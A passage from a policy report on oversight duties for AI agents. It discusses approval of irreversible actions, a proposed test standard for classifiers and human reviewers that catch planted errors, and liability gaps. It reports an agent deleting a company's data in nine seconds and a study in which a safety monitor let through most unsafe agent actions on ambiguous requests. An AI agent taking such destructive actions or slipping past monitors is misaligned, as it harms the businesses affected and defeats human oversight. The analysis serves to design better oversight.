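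The objection doesn't apply to Article 14, because the article doesn't generally require people to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, Article 14 is close to what Anthropic recommends.

The objection is also weaker against rules that require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents that customers had built on its models appeared irreversible. If each approval takes ten seconds, approving 1,000 actions takes almost three hours, but approving only the eight irreversible ones takes 80 seconds. The estimate is rough because a model classified each action without seeing how the customer's whole system worked, so it might, for instance, classify a deletion as reversible when no backup exists. Still, with so few prompts, vendors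 could realistically explain the consequences of each one.

Anthropic's own standard also has a weakness, because a company could argue that an employee with a stop button is in a position to intervene even if the agent acts too fast to be stopped. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds. Someone has to test oversight to find out whether it is effective.

The law could therefore set a standard for results. For example, it could require a company's checks to stop at least 80% of planted errors while blocking no more than 5% of legitimate actions. The second limit is needed because a system that blocked everything would stop every error. The company could meet the standard with people, a classifier or both. Anthropic's testers would have failed the 80% requirement, while auto mode, which stopped 89% of the same commands, would have passed it.

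The result depends heavily on who writes the test. In the study by Ji and colleagues, which used ambiguous requests, auto mode allowed 81% of the agent's unsafe actions, so it would have failed a test made up of such requests. If vendors could choose the errors, they would have reason to choose obvious ones. An independent body should write the tests, include ambiguous requests and keep the questions secret.

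Testing is also expensive, since results depend on the people and the workplace as well as the product. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts testing with checklists, which are cheap but may pass oversight that doesn't work. As a compromise, vendors could test their products on a large scale, while companies that use agents for high-stakes work run smaller tests of their own reviewers. If a vendor's checks stopped 89 of 100 planted errors, their true success rate would plausibly be between 81% and 94%, and the low end of that range would just meet an 80% standard.

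### Which part of the problem each measure addresses

Some of these measures act on demonstrations, some on defaults and some on losses.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on random tasks | Available to any buyer | Nobody | Demonstrations |
| Administrator settings | In use | The deployer's staff | Defaults |
| Earned autonomy | Expert advice | Nobody | Defaults |
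| Autonomy certificates | Proposal | Developers that apply | Claims of autonomy and defaults |
| Microsoft's code | Draft | Microsoft, for its own models | How a model behaves under any default |
| Negotiated contract terms | Depends on the customer | Vendor and customer | Defaults and losses |
| AI Act oversight duties | Apply from December 2027 and August 2028 | Vendors and deployers of high-risk systems | Product design and, through advertising, demonstrations |
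| Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, towards individuals | Losses |
| Insurance exclusions | In use, but optional | Insurer and policyholder | Losses |

Buyers can do the most about demonstrations and defaults, and they don't need a new law. A random trial corrects a misleading video more directly than an FTC case that comes after the sale, and administrators can reverse a vendor's default within a day by changing settings. But a company that uses these measures will still choose the level of autonomy that suits it. If outsiders bear most of the harm, even an accurate trial could lead the company to choose a cheaper agent that leaves those outsiders worse off.

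Measures that affect losses deal with this directly but have the largest gaps. Companies can't claim under the Product Liability Directive, and a contract protects only those who signed it. If a software supplier's agent deleted a small car rental firm's bookings, the firm would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which might cap the claim at a year's fees. Without a useful contract, the firm might have to prove that the supplier or the vendor had been negligent, and it wouldn't have the logs it needed to do so.
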